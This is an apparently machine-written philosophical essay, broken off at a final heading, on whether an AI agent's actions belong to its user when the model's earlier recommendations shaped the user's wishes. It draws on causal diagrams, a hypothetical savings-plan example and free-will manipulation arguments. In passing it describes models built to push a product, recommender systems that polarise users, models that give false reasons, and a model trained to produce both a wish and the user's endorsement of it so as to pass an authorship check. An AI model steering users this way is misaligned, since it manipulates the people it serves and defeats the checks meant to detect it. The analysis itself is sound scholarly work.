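# Attributing an AI's actions to its user when the AI shaped what the user wants

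## How dependence on the user can hide the model's part

Language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to written requests. Many can now also use other software to carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a flight, making a bank transfer or changing a website. Each such action raises the question of whose action it was. Courts face a version of this question because someone who sues over a harm has to show that the defendant caused it. Researchers also face a version of it when they try to find out whether a model does what its users want or follows an aim they don't share.

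The question here is who authored an action, meaning whose preferences the action expresses. An author isn't necessarily to blame for anything, and an action can have two authors.

Under the counterfactual attribution test, a model's action is the user's if the model would have acted otherwise had the user wanted otherwise. The test gives sensible answers in many cases, but it misleads when the model's own earlier outputs produced the user's wish. A wish that the user would not have held, or would have held less strongly, without those outputs is an induced preference. A model that acts on an induced preference easily passes the test because its action does depend on what the user wants, but the result leaves out the model's part in producing the wish.

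### Why the test is attractive

Suppose two models have each enrolled a customer in savings plan X. The obliging model enrols people in whichever plan they want. A developer built the selling model to push plan X, and it would have enrolled its customer in X whatever she wanted. The records look the same for both models, since each customer wanted X and got X. To tell the models apart, one has to ask what each would have done if its customer had wanted plan Y, because only the obliging model would have enrolled her in Y.

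*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to the question of what counts as an agent. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider. The attribution test varies the user's wish instead of the effects of the action, but it similarly excludes actions that suit the user by luck.

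A related paper on language-model agents, *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), divides an episode into the user's prompt, the agent's actions, the feedback from the environment and the report to the user. It then estimates which report the user would have received from a different prompt under the same conditions. The method is meant to predict outcomes, not to assign authorship, but its set-up is relevant here because the episode begins with the prompt and leaves out whatever led the user to write it.

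The test also fits much of what ordinary people think. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories in which money disappears from hacked bank accounts, and asked them to rate each party's causal role from 0 to 100. When the user told an AI system to make money by hacking the accounts, participants rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose hacking by itself, the ratings were 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. So participants gave the user the larger role when the user chose the means as well as the goal, which is where the hacking depends most plainly on what the user wanted.

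Participants' judgments reflected more than how much the loss depended on each party, though. Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the loss would have been without the user and without the AI. For the story in which the user ordered the hacking, the two answers did not differ reliably, yet participants still judged the user the greater cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as a tool under the user's control, lacking autonomy. If so, participants treated the user's instruction as the start of the action, and nothing in the stories prompted them to ask why the user gave it.

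### Causal diagrams and interventions

To see what lies behind an instruction, it helps to draw it. A causal diagram is a picture of what directly affects what. Each quantity gets a letter, called a variable because it can take different values, and an arrow runs from one variable to another where the first directly affects the second. Four variables are enough here:

- B is what the user would want unprompted.
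- O is the model's earlier output, for example a recommendation.
- W is the user's present wish.
- A is the model's later action.

The arrows are B → W, O → W and W → A. What the user would have wanted anyway (B) and what the model wrote earlier (O) both affect the user's present wish (W), which affects the action (A). There is no arrow directly from O to A because, in this simple case, the earlier output affects the action only through the wish. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) contains a closely related diagram for a system that chooses posts to show a user, with one variable for the user's original opinions and another for the opinions the posts have influenced.

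The other tool is the intervention, which means setting a variable rather than observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the difference with a barometer. Atmospheric pressure moves the barometer's needle and also brings storms, so seeing the needle drop is a reason to expect a storm. If someone pushes the needle down with a finger, its position is no longer a reason to expect one, because the finger has replaced the pressure as its cause. The diagram then has no arrow from pressure to needle.

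Like the finger, an intervention sets one variable to a chosen value. It removes every arrow that normally runs into that variable and leaves all other connections as they were. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(W = X), which means that something outside the system gave the wish W the value X. The causal effect of one variable on another is the difference in the second when the first is set to one value rather than another.

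Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable if some intervention on the variable would change the decision while all the background chance factors stay the same. This definition lets us state the counterfactual attribution test exactly, as a test of whether the model's action responds to the user's present wish. In the diagram, that means intervening on the wish (W) and seeing whether the action (A) changes.

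### Plan X

In a hypothetical example, a model helps people choose between savings plans X and Y and then enrols them. Without a recommendation, 20% of users would want X and 80% would want Y. The model recommends X to everyone, which changes the minds of 75% of those who would have wanted Y, or 60% of all users. Those who would have wanted X anyway still do, so 80% of users now want X. The model enrols users in the plan they now want 95% of the time and mistakenly enrols them in the other plan 5% of the time.

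If an intervention sets the user's wish to X, the model has a 95% chance of enrolling the user in X. If it sets the wish to Y, that chance falls to 5%. Changing the wish therefore changes the probability by 90 percentage points out of a possible 100, so the test attributes the action to the user.

Next, leave the wish alone and intervene on the earlier output. Replace the recommendation with something neutral, say an even-handed description that leaves everyone wanting what they would have wanted unprompted. The chance of X has two parts, the users who want X and get it, and the users who want Y and get X by mistake:

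- After the recommendation: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77
- After the neutral output: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23

The recommendation shifts the action by 54 points.

| Variable set by intervention | Chance of X | Chance of X in the alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's present wish (W) | 95% if the wish is X | 5% if the wish is Y | 90 points |
| Model's earlier output (O) | 77% after the recommendation | 23% after a neutral output | 54 points |

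Both figures are correct, but they measure different things and aren't shares of one total. The attribution test produces the 90 and could not have produced the 54, because setting W removes the arrow from O to W. The recommendation could affect the action only through that arrow.

The test's result does not depend on how many users the recommendation moved. If it had moved none of the users who wanted Y, its effect on the action would be zero, and the test would still give 90 points. If it had moved all of them, its effect would be 72 points, and the test would again give 90. In general, the recommendation's effect is the share of users it could move (0.80), times the fraction of those it does move, times the test's own result (0.90). A model that follows the user's present wish more reliably therefore also carries more of its earlier influence into the action. If it never slipped, the test's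 figure would rise from 90 to 100 points, and the recommendation's effect would rise from 54 to 60.

Designers of recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees, faced this problem before language models made it pressing. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note that the usual measures of engagement don't account for changes in preference, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would score well as long as the user stayed engaged. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) call the problem "user tampering". According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a learning algorithm in their simulation polarised users with its early recommendations, then had steadier success with later ones that catered to the polarisation.

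The 54 points can arise without a scheme of that kind. In the discussion beneath Armstrong and Gorman's online essay *Counterfactual control incentives*, a member of Everitt's group acknowledged that a system with no incentive to control people's opinions may still influence them as a side effect. A model that recommends X because X is cheaper, and has no tendency to steer anyone, has the same arrow from O to W. The example doesn't establish how strong that arrow is in real language models, which is an empirical question.

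### Lost evidence is not contrary evidence

The model shifted the action by 54 points, which undermines an argument for the user's authorship. This doesn't show that the action was really the model's, because a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it fails.

Philosophers of knowledge describe this with a distinction that Matthew McGrath takes from John Pollock. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. Suppose a wall looks red and you infer that it is red. If a trustworthy friend tells you that she painted it white this morning, you have a rebutting defeater. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on it, you have an undercutting one. The wall may well be red, since red walls also look red under red lamps, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

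The recommendation plays the same role as the red lamp. The evidence that the user is the author was that the action changes with the user's wish. Learning that the model produced the wish doesn't change the 90-point result. But the test gives 90 points whether the model persuaded everyone or no one, so it can't help us tell whether the wish came from the user or the model.

How much support is lost depends on what else one knows. McGrath counts both a reduction in support and a total loss of it as defeat, and the plan X example can involve either. Of every 80 users who now want X, 20 would have wanted it anyway. If nothing else is known about a customer, there is still a one-in-four chance that the recommendation made no difference to which plan she wants, but that chance no longer applies if she had asked for Y an hour earlier.

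The claim that the model is the author needs its own argument, and the 54 points give it only weak support. A heatwave changes what people want to buy, but no one calls it the author of their purchases. The recommendation may also have passed along someone else's preference. Perhaps the developer wrote an instruction to favour X, or the company that runs plan X paid for the favour. In that case, if the preference that the enrolment expresses isn't the user's, it belongs to the developer or the advertiser, and the model only passed it on. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their story, participants gave the developer a large causal role and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. People can be wrong about authorship, but this result suggests that considering only the user and the model leaves out someone who matters.

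An induced preference may still be the user's own. A patient may want a drug she had never heard of until a doctor explained what it does. If a model had given the explanation, her wish would be an induced preference by the definition above. Yet if she read about the side effects, asked questions and thought it over for a week, most people would call the wish hers. Some of the 60% whom the recommendation moved to plan X may be like this patient. Others may have clicked on the first thing they saw, and the diagram shows both with the same arrow.

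### Whether the wish is the user's own

The counterfactual attribution test is a good way to tell whether an action came from the user's wish, and in the plan X example it clearly did. But the test doesn't establish whether the wish is the user's own. People who treat it as a test of authorship are assuming that a wish belongs to whoever has it, which may be true but needs defending.

Philosophers have disputed that assumption for decades, mostly in the debate about free will and mainly through manipulation arguments. In these arguments, a philosopher describes an agent whose motives someone else engineered and asks what separates that agent from an ordinary one. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) collects the standard examples. In one by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum's reasoning strongly egoistic,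 and he decides to kill a man called White, which he would not have done otherwise. In one by Alfred Mele, a team of psychologists erases the values of a kind woman, Sally, while she sleeps and implants those of a killer. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour, finds on reflection that it fits her values perfectly, and acts on it. In another of Mele's, the goddess Diana creates a zygote, knowing that in her deterministic universe it will grow into a man, Ernie, who performs a particular action thirty years later.

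A deterministic universe is one in which the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. The argument in its usual form has two premises:

1. The manipulated agent is neither free nor responsible for the action.
2. No difference that bears on freedom or responsibility separates the manipulated agent from an ordinary agent in a deterministic universe.

It follows that ordinary agents in a deterministic universe are not free or responsible either. This is an argument against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true.

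Compatibilists have two main replies, a distinction De Marco and Cyr trace to McKenna's *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008). A hard-line reply rejects premise 1 and accepts that the manipulated agent is responsible. In *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014), McKenna describes his own hard line as resistance to an "attractive intuitive judgment". A soft-line reply rejects premise 2 and holds that manipulation differs from ordinary causation in some way that matters. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, a soft-liner must hold that agents in some of the cases fail to meet some plausible condition on responsibility. De Marco and Cyr find that soft-liners look for this condition either in how the action relates to the manipulator or in how the manipulation bypassed the victim's own capacities. The same philosopher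 may take the hard line about Ernie and the soft line about Sally.

The plan X example doesn't depend on determinism, but the hard-line and soft-line replies still apply to it. Someone inclined to the hard-line reply will say that the user who now wants X is the author of the request, wherever the wish came from. Those who prefer the soft-line reply will look for a feature that distinguishes the recommendation from the influence of newspapers, friends and doctors, which also lead people to want things. The comparison is slightly imperfect, because the free-will debate is about responsibility rather than authorship. A recommendation is also a much weaker influence than a button wired to someone's neurons, since a quarter of the users who originally wanted Y still wanted it after hearing the recommendation.

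A larger difference is who performs the action. Plum kills White, Sally kills her neighbour, and Ernie performs his own action, all after the manipulators have finished their work, so the debate can concentrate on the person manipulated. Carro and Lagnado tested a similar arrangement when they swapped the roles in their stories so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human the greater cause. In the plan X example, the party that shaped the wish also carries it out, and the user's contribution is to want something and ask for it. A closer human parallel would be a broker who talks a client into a fund and then places the order. One can hold that the client's wish for the fund is fully hers and still think that the purchase also expresses the broker's preferences.

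## Structuralism: the user's present state of mind decides

Some philosophers, called structuralists, think that the origin of a wish does not affect whose wish it is. In their view, whether an agent is directly responsible for an action depends only on the agent's psychology at the time of the action. A structuralist judging plan X would therefore look at how the user's wish fits with the rest of her mind today and ignore how the model helped to form it.

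The word "directly" allows history to matter in some cases. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, gives the example of someone who freely gets drunk, planning to drive home. By the time he is at the wheel, he may have no control over what he does, but he is still responsible because of his earlier choice. McKenna thinks every theorist should accept this. By the same reasoning, a user who asks a model to nag her into saving more is partly responsible for the wish that results. The dispute is about actions for which a person's responsibility doesn't depend on an earlier choice.

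### Standing behind a desire

Harry Frankfurt, the best-known structuralist, starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. For example, two addicts might both be unable to stop using their drug, but the willing addict is glad that his craving moves him, while the unwilling addict fights hers and loses. Frankfurt calls the craving a first-order desire. He uses the term second-order volition for a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. When a person is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by, he identifies with it, and Frankfurt holds him responsible for acting on it.

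In a passage that McKenna quotes, Frankfurt writes that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter" how he came to have it. Frankfurt accepts that even if a manipulator gave a person an entirely new character, that person would still be responsible for what he then did. His reason is that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he sees no relevant difference between natural forces and another person's designs. He also requires that the desire be fairly well integrated with the person's other desires and attitudes. A desire that fits with nothing else in him is foreign to him, even if he happens to approve of it.

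Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025) names Gary Watson and Frankfurt as leading defenders of this kind of view. Watson looks to a person's values instead of her second-order desires. Talbert's *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (2009) recalls his example of a woman with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She doesn't value the child's drowning, so the urge doesn't represent what she wants in the sense that matters. Watson also observes that strong desires seldom overpower us. More often they seduce us, which means that we are partly persuaded that acting on them is worthwhile. Being seduced in this way explains what someone did, but it is usually a poor excuse.

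Suppose the recommendation changed a user's preference from plan Y to plan X. She has looked at the fees and the risk, hopes to retire early, and is glad she changed her mind. She identifies with her wish for plan X, as Frankfurt requires, and the wish fits her values, as Watson requires. Structuralists will therefore attribute both the wish and the enrolment to her.

If structuralists are right, the undercutting defeater fails. A red lamp undermines the belief that a wall is red because looking red is only evidence of being red. For a structuralist, standing behind a wish is what owning it consists of, not just evidence of owning it. The attribution test can't show where the wish came from, but on this view we don't need to know. The test still needs to be paired with a separate check that the user stands behind the wish.

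That check sorts users differently from a check on where their wishes came from. Some users who want X because of the recommendation will stand behind that wish, while some who would have wanted X anyway may not, such as a man who would have picked X only because it came first in the list.

### Ann and Beth

Mele's case of two philosophers is the standard challenge to structuralism. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann, and brainwashers who erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Neither woman knows about this. Beth is surprised by her new zest for work and guesses that she had grown tired of her old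 life. She examines her new values, finds that they fully support a life of philosophy, and embraces that life wholeheartedly.

Beth now meets Frankfurt's conditions just as well as Ann does. Yet Mele finds it hard not to see Beth as unfree in a large part of her life. Since the two women's present minds match in every relevant respect, he concludes that the difference must lie in how they acquired their values, which would make structuralism false.

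The plan X user is much better off than Beth. She was given a recommendation, which is a form of persuasion, whereas the dean turned to brainwashing Beth only after persuasion had failed. One could therefore agree with Mele about Beth and still call the user the author of her enrolment. But if wholehearted endorsement isn't enough to make Beth's values her own, it isn't enough to make the user the author either, so calling her the author must also depend on how she came to want plan X.

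### Pereboom's cases in reverse

The hard-line reply to manipulation arguments, which accepts that the manipulated agent may be responsible, offers structuralists one defence. McKenna developed it in 2008 against Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, which aims to show that nobody is responsible if determinism is true. In all four cases Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. He also meets the leading compatibilist conditions each time: no irresistible desire drives him, he identifies with the desire he acts on, he responds to reasons in a sane and stable way, and he is able to regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. Only the causes change:

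1. Radio control: neuroscientists created Plum and produce his every mental state, moment by moment, with a radio-like device. (The neuroscientists with the button come from a later version of this case.)
2. Programming: neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they can't control him directly.
3. Upbringing: Plum's home and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to prevent it.
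4. Ordinary determinism: Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe.

Pereboom begins with a case in which Plum is controlled by radio, and he expects us to judge that Plum isn't responsible. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is relevant to responsibility, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either.

McKenna runs the cases in the opposite direction, starting with the ordinary Plum, who can feel remorse, resentment and pride and went through the same moral development as any healthy adult. The two sides disagree about whether he is responsible, so neither may assume an answer at the outset. If no step between the cases makes a difference, the question must also be open for the Plum under radio control. McKenna concludes only that it isn't clear that this Plum lacks responsibility, which is enough to cast doubt on the argument's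 first premise.

Pereboom answers that someone who is undecided about the ordinary case should be willing to learn from a clearer one, and he thinks the manipulation cases are clearer. McKenna concedes that they should move an undecided person some way towards Pereboom's conclusion, but he thinks other cases support the opposite conclusion. Nomy Arpaly points out that a religious conversion or the birth of a child can transform someone's values without her having chosen the change. McKenna adds the case of a woman who, as a child, watched a parent die slowly under an early and brutal form of chemotherapy, and who came to value living life to the full. Few people would deny that she is free when she acts on that value, and Pereboom accepts that denying it counts against his position.

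Other compatibilists argue that the manipulated agent fails to meet some condition for responsibility. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) defends a soft-line reply of this kind, but only to the radio-control case. McKenna thinks such replies only delay the problem, because an opponent can usually revise the story until Plum meets the missing condition.

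A recommendation is closer to an upbringing than to radio control, since it gives the user something to consider and leaves the reasoning to her. If the question of responsibility is open even under radio control, it is surely open for her. But leaving the question open doesn't establish the structuralist's claim that the user is the author.

### Suzie Instant

In his 2012 paper, McKenna responds directly to Mele's case of Ann and Beth. In Mele's version, neither woman could have done anything but work, given her values. McKenna changes the case so that both could have done otherwise, because a structuralist may reasonably require that ability. He admits that the difference in their histories still strongly supports the judgment that only Ann is free. He then introduces a case that counts against that judgment.

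In one thought experiment, a god creates Suzie Instant as a healthy thirty-year-old with false memories of a normal life. She has values that she can't simply drop, and she wrongly believes that she worked for years to acquire them. She chooses to finish an article over the weekend instead of going to her sister's wedding, as her values recommend, though she could have gone. The same god also creates Suzie Normal, but as a zygote. She grows up normally, and at thirty she has exactly the same mind and makes the same choice. Compatibilists can hardly deny that Suzie Normal acts freely. McKenna finds it arbitrary to deny that Suzie Instant does merely because the causes of her state of mind came all at once instead of over thirty years. Beth's present mind could match Suzie Instant's, so if a present state of mind is enough for Suzie Instant to act freely, it should be enough for Beth.

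One can also run this argument backwards, and McKenna says so. Anyone who is sure that Beth is unfree can conclude that Suzie Instant is unfree too. To tip the balance, he offers four explanations of why Beth might seem unfree even if she isn't:

- Ann is responsible for more than Beth is. She is responsible for becoming someone who works all weekend, as well as for working.
- The dean violated Beth's rights, and we may wrongly think that holding her responsible means overlooking this.
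- We may not be imagining Beth as a full person. If she insulted your child or cheated you out of money, resentment might not seem out of place.
- There can be good reasons to go easy on someone who deserves blame, and what the dean did to Beth may be one.

These are plausible explanations of the intuition, but they don't show that it is mistaken. Mele can also allow that Suzie Instant is responsible, if such a being is possible, while denying that Beth is, because his condition excludes only certain kinds of history and nobody erased any of Suzie's values. McKenna remains officially agnostic in the 2012 paper, and Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, lists a later paper of McKenna's among the historical theories.

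### Implanted values and the judgments they express

Talbert gives a more positive reason to think Beth is responsible. He holds that blame is a response to what people's actions express about their regard for others. The relevant fact about a desire is therefore whether the person treats it as a reason.

Talbert explains the alternative with an example from Warren Quinn, who imagined being in a state that made him turn on any radio he saw, although he had no interest in music or news and didn't mind silence. Talbert calls this an urge, as distinct from a desire proper, in which the person sees something in favour of the act. If a manipulator implanted an overwhelming urge, the victim wouldn't be responsible for acting on it, because the act would express none of her judgments. But an equally strong natural urge would also excuse her, so the manipulation isn't what excuses her.

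Unlike urges, Beth's new values explain her actions in the normal way, by informing her judgments about what to do. Talbert imagines that, in her new zeal, she deliberately injures Ann to hold back Ann's research. Telling Ann not to blame Beth would mean asking Ann to treat the injury as an accident or an attack by a wild animal. He also asks when Beth would become responsible if she isn't responsible now. It seems absurd that she could go ten years without doing anything that deserves praise or blame. Time to reflect wouldn't obviously make her responsible, since the brainwashing would taint her later review of her values as much as her first one.

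Talbert then asks where an inquiry into a person's history could stop. In another of Mele's stories, manipulators copy the values of Chuck, a killer who deliberately made himself ruthless. But only someone who already found a killer's life attractive would set out to do that, and Chuck didn't choose to find it attractive. If people must be responsible for becoming who they are, the inquiry must go back until it reaches influences that nobody chose. Similarly, a user who would have wanted savings plan Y unprompted also got that wish from somewhere, perhaps from her parents or a newspaper column. This is a serious problem for anyone who requires wishes to be self-made, but less so for someone who, like Mele, only rules out particular kinds of interference.

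Talbert writes about blame, but his central idea also applies well to blameless actions such as joining a savings plan, because authorship, like blame, is about what an action expresses. If the user takes the low fees of plan X as a reason to join it, her enrolment expresses that judgment, even if she first heard about the fees from the model.

### Wishes that fit the rest of the mind

Matheson gives a fuller account of the integration Frankfurt requires. On this account, a person owns a mental item, such as a desire, if and only if it is part of, or partly grounded by, a coherent set of psychological states. She owns an action if and only if it stems from a mental item she owns. The set can include beliefs, memories, values and plans as well as desires. It can be coherent without being consistent, so someone torn about giving to charity may own both the desire to give and the desire not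 to.

To make coherence less abstract, Matheson imagines an ideal narrator with access to all of a person's actual mental states. An action stems from a coherent set of these states if the narrator could tell an intelligible story about why the person did it, given who she is, what she remembers and what she plans. Her memories needn't be accurate, since Matheson is concerned with her present mind rather than her real past.

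Two bank robbers show how the condition works. Larry goes on stage with a hypnotist, Garibaldi, hoping to lose his fear of clowns. Garibaldi instead implants a desire to rob a bank and a second-order desire to act on it, and the next day Larry robs the bank. The narrator can say that Larry wanted to do it and wanted to want to, but nothing in his memories or plans leads up to the robbery or follows from it. Larry's desires are ordered as Frankfurt's hierarchy requires, yet Matheson concludes that they aren't his own. Harry robs banks regularly, but he wasn't going to rob this one until Garibaldi made his existing reasons more vivid to him. Matheson counts that robbery as Harry's own, because a motivational poster could have had the same effect.

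Induced preferences divide in a similar way. Consider three users who now want plan X because of a model:

- The first saw the word "recommended" and clicked. She needs her money in two years, X locks it up for ten, and she can't say what drew her to it.
- The second has always disliked paying fees, and the model told her that X has the lowest.
- The third has talked to the model about money every week for a year. She has come to think of cautious saving as timid, has begun to follow the markets, and now plans to retire at fifty. Plan X suits all of this.

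The user who clicked is like Larry, and Matheson's condition excludes her wish because it is sudden and isolated. The user who dislikes fees is like Harry, and her wish meets the condition. So does the wish of the user who had a year of conversations, even though the attitudes that support it came from the same source as the wish. The condition therefore excludes a desire that was changed alone but can allow one if the same influence also changed the attitudes around it.

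Matheson addresses the most thorough kind of influence with a version of the Sally case, in which manipulators give a kind woman the values of a killer overnight. If her memories stay intact, they clash with her new values, and the narrator's story is no longer coherent. If the manipulators replace her memories too, she is in effect a new person, who is responsible for her own actions but not for her predecessor's. Neither answer applies to the user who changed over a year, because she remembers changing her mind about money and is plainly still the same person. A defender of the condition has to say that the wish is hers, which isn't absurd, since people acquire tastes from friends and spouses in much the same way.

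The change doesn't have to be slow, however. Matheson allows that a single implanted memory, say of a religious experience, could make the kind woman's overnight change intelligible, and he accepts that she would then be responsible for what she did. This matters for language models because they can supply an explanation along with a recommendation, and a good enough explanation might make a user's new wish intelligible within an afternoon.

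### Asking the user

A structuralist check needs no record of past conversations, which is a large practical advantage. The records may be incomplete or scattered across several products, and reading them would invade the user's privacy. Instead, someone can ask the user why she wants plan X, how it fits with her other plans, what would change her mind, and whether she is glad to want it. The model could ask these questions before enrolling her. The same questions would also work for a wish that came from an advertisement or a brother-in-law.

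The user's answers are only evidence about her state of mind, though. Matheson makes the narrator an imaginary being because studies in social psychology suggest that people are often wrong about their own motives. A real check would depend on the user's own account, which he was trying to avoid.

The model may also have shaped the answers. In the causal diagram, the model's earlier output (O) affects the user's wish (W). A further variable, E, represents her endorsement of the wish on reflection. If the recommendation came with reasons, O also affects E. The check tests whether W and E agree, but they may agree because O is a common cause of both.

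For example, suppose two models each move 60 of every 100 users from plan Y to plan X. The first just recommends X, and 15 of the 60 stand behind their new wish when questioned. The second also gives reasons chosen to suit each user, and 55 of the 60 stand behind theirs. By the structuralist check, many more of the second model's users count as having authored their enrolment. That seems right if the reasons are good, because understanding the case for a plan is part of making the choice one's own. But false reasons could produce the same figures. And a developer who trained a model to do well on this check would be rewarding it for producing both the wish and the user's endorsement of it.

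How much this should worry a structuralist depends on what the model changed. If the user is only repeating the model's phrases, her answers don't match her present state of mind. Better questions might reveal the mismatch, such as asking her to apply her reasons to a plan she hasn't seen before. If she has come to hold the reasons herself, her answers are accurate, and by the structuralist's standard the wish is her own. Anyone who still feels that something has gone wrong is disagreeing with structuralism itself.

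### Responsibility for the influence

Structuralists can say that a manipulator did something wrong without denying that the resulting wish is the manipulated person's own. Talbert argues that the dean's brainwashing of Beth is so offensive because he judged her likely objections less important than his own aims. If a stroke had changed her in the same way, nobody would have wronged her, but she would be just as responsible for her later actions. Matheson holds that two people can each be fully responsible for the same act, as they can be when they act together. Blaming Garibaldi for the robbery therefore doesn't reduce Harry's responsibility.

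Suppose the model misled a customer about the fees of plan X, and she now wants X for several reasons of her own. A structuralist can say that the enrolment was hers and also that the recommendation wronged her, so the company owes her a correction and perhaps a free transfer to plan Y. Whether a language model can be blameworthy is a further question. If it can't, the developer or whoever paid for the recommendation is responsible for it. In either case, the 54-percentage-point increase in the chance of enrolment in X is still a useful measure of the recommendation's influence.

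Structuralism gives a condition for the enrolment to be the user's, but the enrolment can meet it without being hers alone. Like the broker's order for the fund, it may also express someone else's preference, and asking the user can't settle whether it does. That requires examining the model, for instance by checking whether it recommends X even to people for whom Y is plainly better.

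## Historicism: how the wish was formed decides

Historicists think that two users could want savings plan X for the same reasons, endorse the wish equally firmly, and still differ in whether the wish is their own, because they came to want the plan in different ways. If historicists are right, the undercutting defeater stands.

Collins and de Haan (2023) describe historicism as popular among contemporary philosophers. Mele, who has defended it since the 1990s, calls it externalism. He claims that people are sometimes directly responsible for an action partly because of how they came to be in the state of mind that produced it. In such a case, the person could have reached exactly the same state of mind another way, done the same thing, and not been responsible. History may often make no difference on this view, but structuralism would be refuted by a single pair of people who act the same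 way from the same state of mind and differ in responsibility.

### Overnight reversals

Mele looks for that pair in stories where someone's values change overnight. He thinks the most powerful ones are about people who had worked to make themselves who they were. Sally's values change for the worse, but in other stories the change is for the better. De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, discusses Mele's case of two fathers. Pat felt guilty about being a mediocre father and spent years turning himself into a wonderful one. Paul was also a mediocre father but had long identified with his selfish values. Then, while he slept, scientists implanted much of Pat's outlook in him and erased whatever competed with it. Paul wakes up surprised that he cares more about his daughter than about the new car he wanted. He reflects, wholeheartedly embraces his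 new values, and takes out a large loan to pay for her first year at college. Pat takes out a loan for his own daughter too. It seems that Pat acts freely and that Paul doesn't.

Paul's case is harder for structuralists to explain away than the case of Ann and Beth. McKenna suggested that Beth seems unfree merely because there are reasons to go easy on her. That can't explain Paul's case, because he has done nothing blameworthy. A violation of the victim's rights can't explain every such judgment either. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, describe Natalie, a sweet woman who becomes a killer because of a strange electromagnetic storm over her house. De Marco and Cyr expect many people to judge that she isn't responsible, even though no one violated her rights.

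Like Ann, Pat is responsible for more than his counterpart, Paul, because he made himself the father he is. That would explain why Pat deserves more credit overall, but it doesn't obviously explain why Paul seems to deserve none for the loan. Like most arguments from cases, though, this one is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks Paul does deserve credit.

### Mele's four conditions

In his book *Manipulated Agents* (2019), Mele turns these judgments into a rule, which he labels NFMR. A person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for the action, if all four of the following are true:

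1. For years, until manipulators intervened, the person's values ruled out even acquiring a desire to do that kind of thing.
2. The person was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which the person didn't consent and for which the person isn't responsible, suddenly and radically transformed those values and made the action attractive.
4. No earlier values are left to support doing otherwise. Either the person can do otherwise only because of values that the manipulation also produced, and which are radically unlike the old ones, or the new values leave the person unable to do otherwise.

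The inability in the last condition is the kind Martin Luther reportedly expressed when he said he could do no other. De Marco explains that someone with this inability sees the situation so clearly that only one choice is possible, and nothing has impaired his rational control. Paul meets all four conditions. Pat is equally unable to refuse his daughter, but he doesn't meet the third condition because he developed his values himself.

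The typical user who wants plan X because a model recommended it meets none of them. Her earlier values didn't rule out wanting X. She preferred Y, perhaps mildly, and plenty of people with similar values prefer X. She may never have had a long-standing view about savings plans to be responsible for. She asked for the recommendation, and it changed her mind about a product without transforming her values. It didn't erase anything either. If, before reading it, she cared about being able to withdraw her money, she still does, and that gives her a reason to refuse X.

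Some users come closer. Suppose plan X invests in tobacco companies, and one user has refused to own tobacco shares since her father died of lung cancer. Her values rule out wanting such a plan, and she may well be responsible for those values. But a model is unlikely to get her into plan X by transforming them overnight. It is much more likely to avoid mentioning the tobacco shares, in which case her values are intact and her ignorance excuses her. A model could also wear down her objection over a year of conversations, but then the change would be neither sudden nor very recent.

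Mele's four conditions therefore don't settle most chatbot cases. In these cases, the chatbot usually influences the user gradually, at her invitation, and without removing her old values. Any one of these features is enough to keep a case from meeting all four conditions. That doesn't show that the user is responsible, because Mele offers meeting the four conditions as only one way of not being responsible.

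Mele also describes Mike, a little rascal who would have been unkind to a playmate if manipulators hadn't replaced his values with those of a nicer boy while he slept. Mike is too young to have long-standing values for which he is responsible, so Mele's four conditions don't apply to him. Mele is still strongly disinclined to hold him responsible for being kind the next morning. The manipulators implanted the new values without Mike's consent, the new values were very different from the ones they erased, and Mike had no chance of acting kindly without the manipulation. Mele adds that people can sometimes be responsible for actions that come from implanted values, so he doesn't treat implanting as decisive in itself.

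A user whom the recommendation moved to plan X shares little with Mike except that she would almost certainly have acted differently without the influence. The same is true of anyone who acts on an induced preference, including the patient who learned about a drug from her doctor. A useful condition for chatbots would have to be easier to meet than Mele's four parts together but harder to meet than the definition of an induced preference. Philosophers have done little to supply one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, few people have explored how ordinary manipulation relates to the thorough kind in the free-will literature. The three candidates below come from authors who were mostly thinking about brainwashers, surgeons, upbringing or torture.

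### Influence that bypasses judgment

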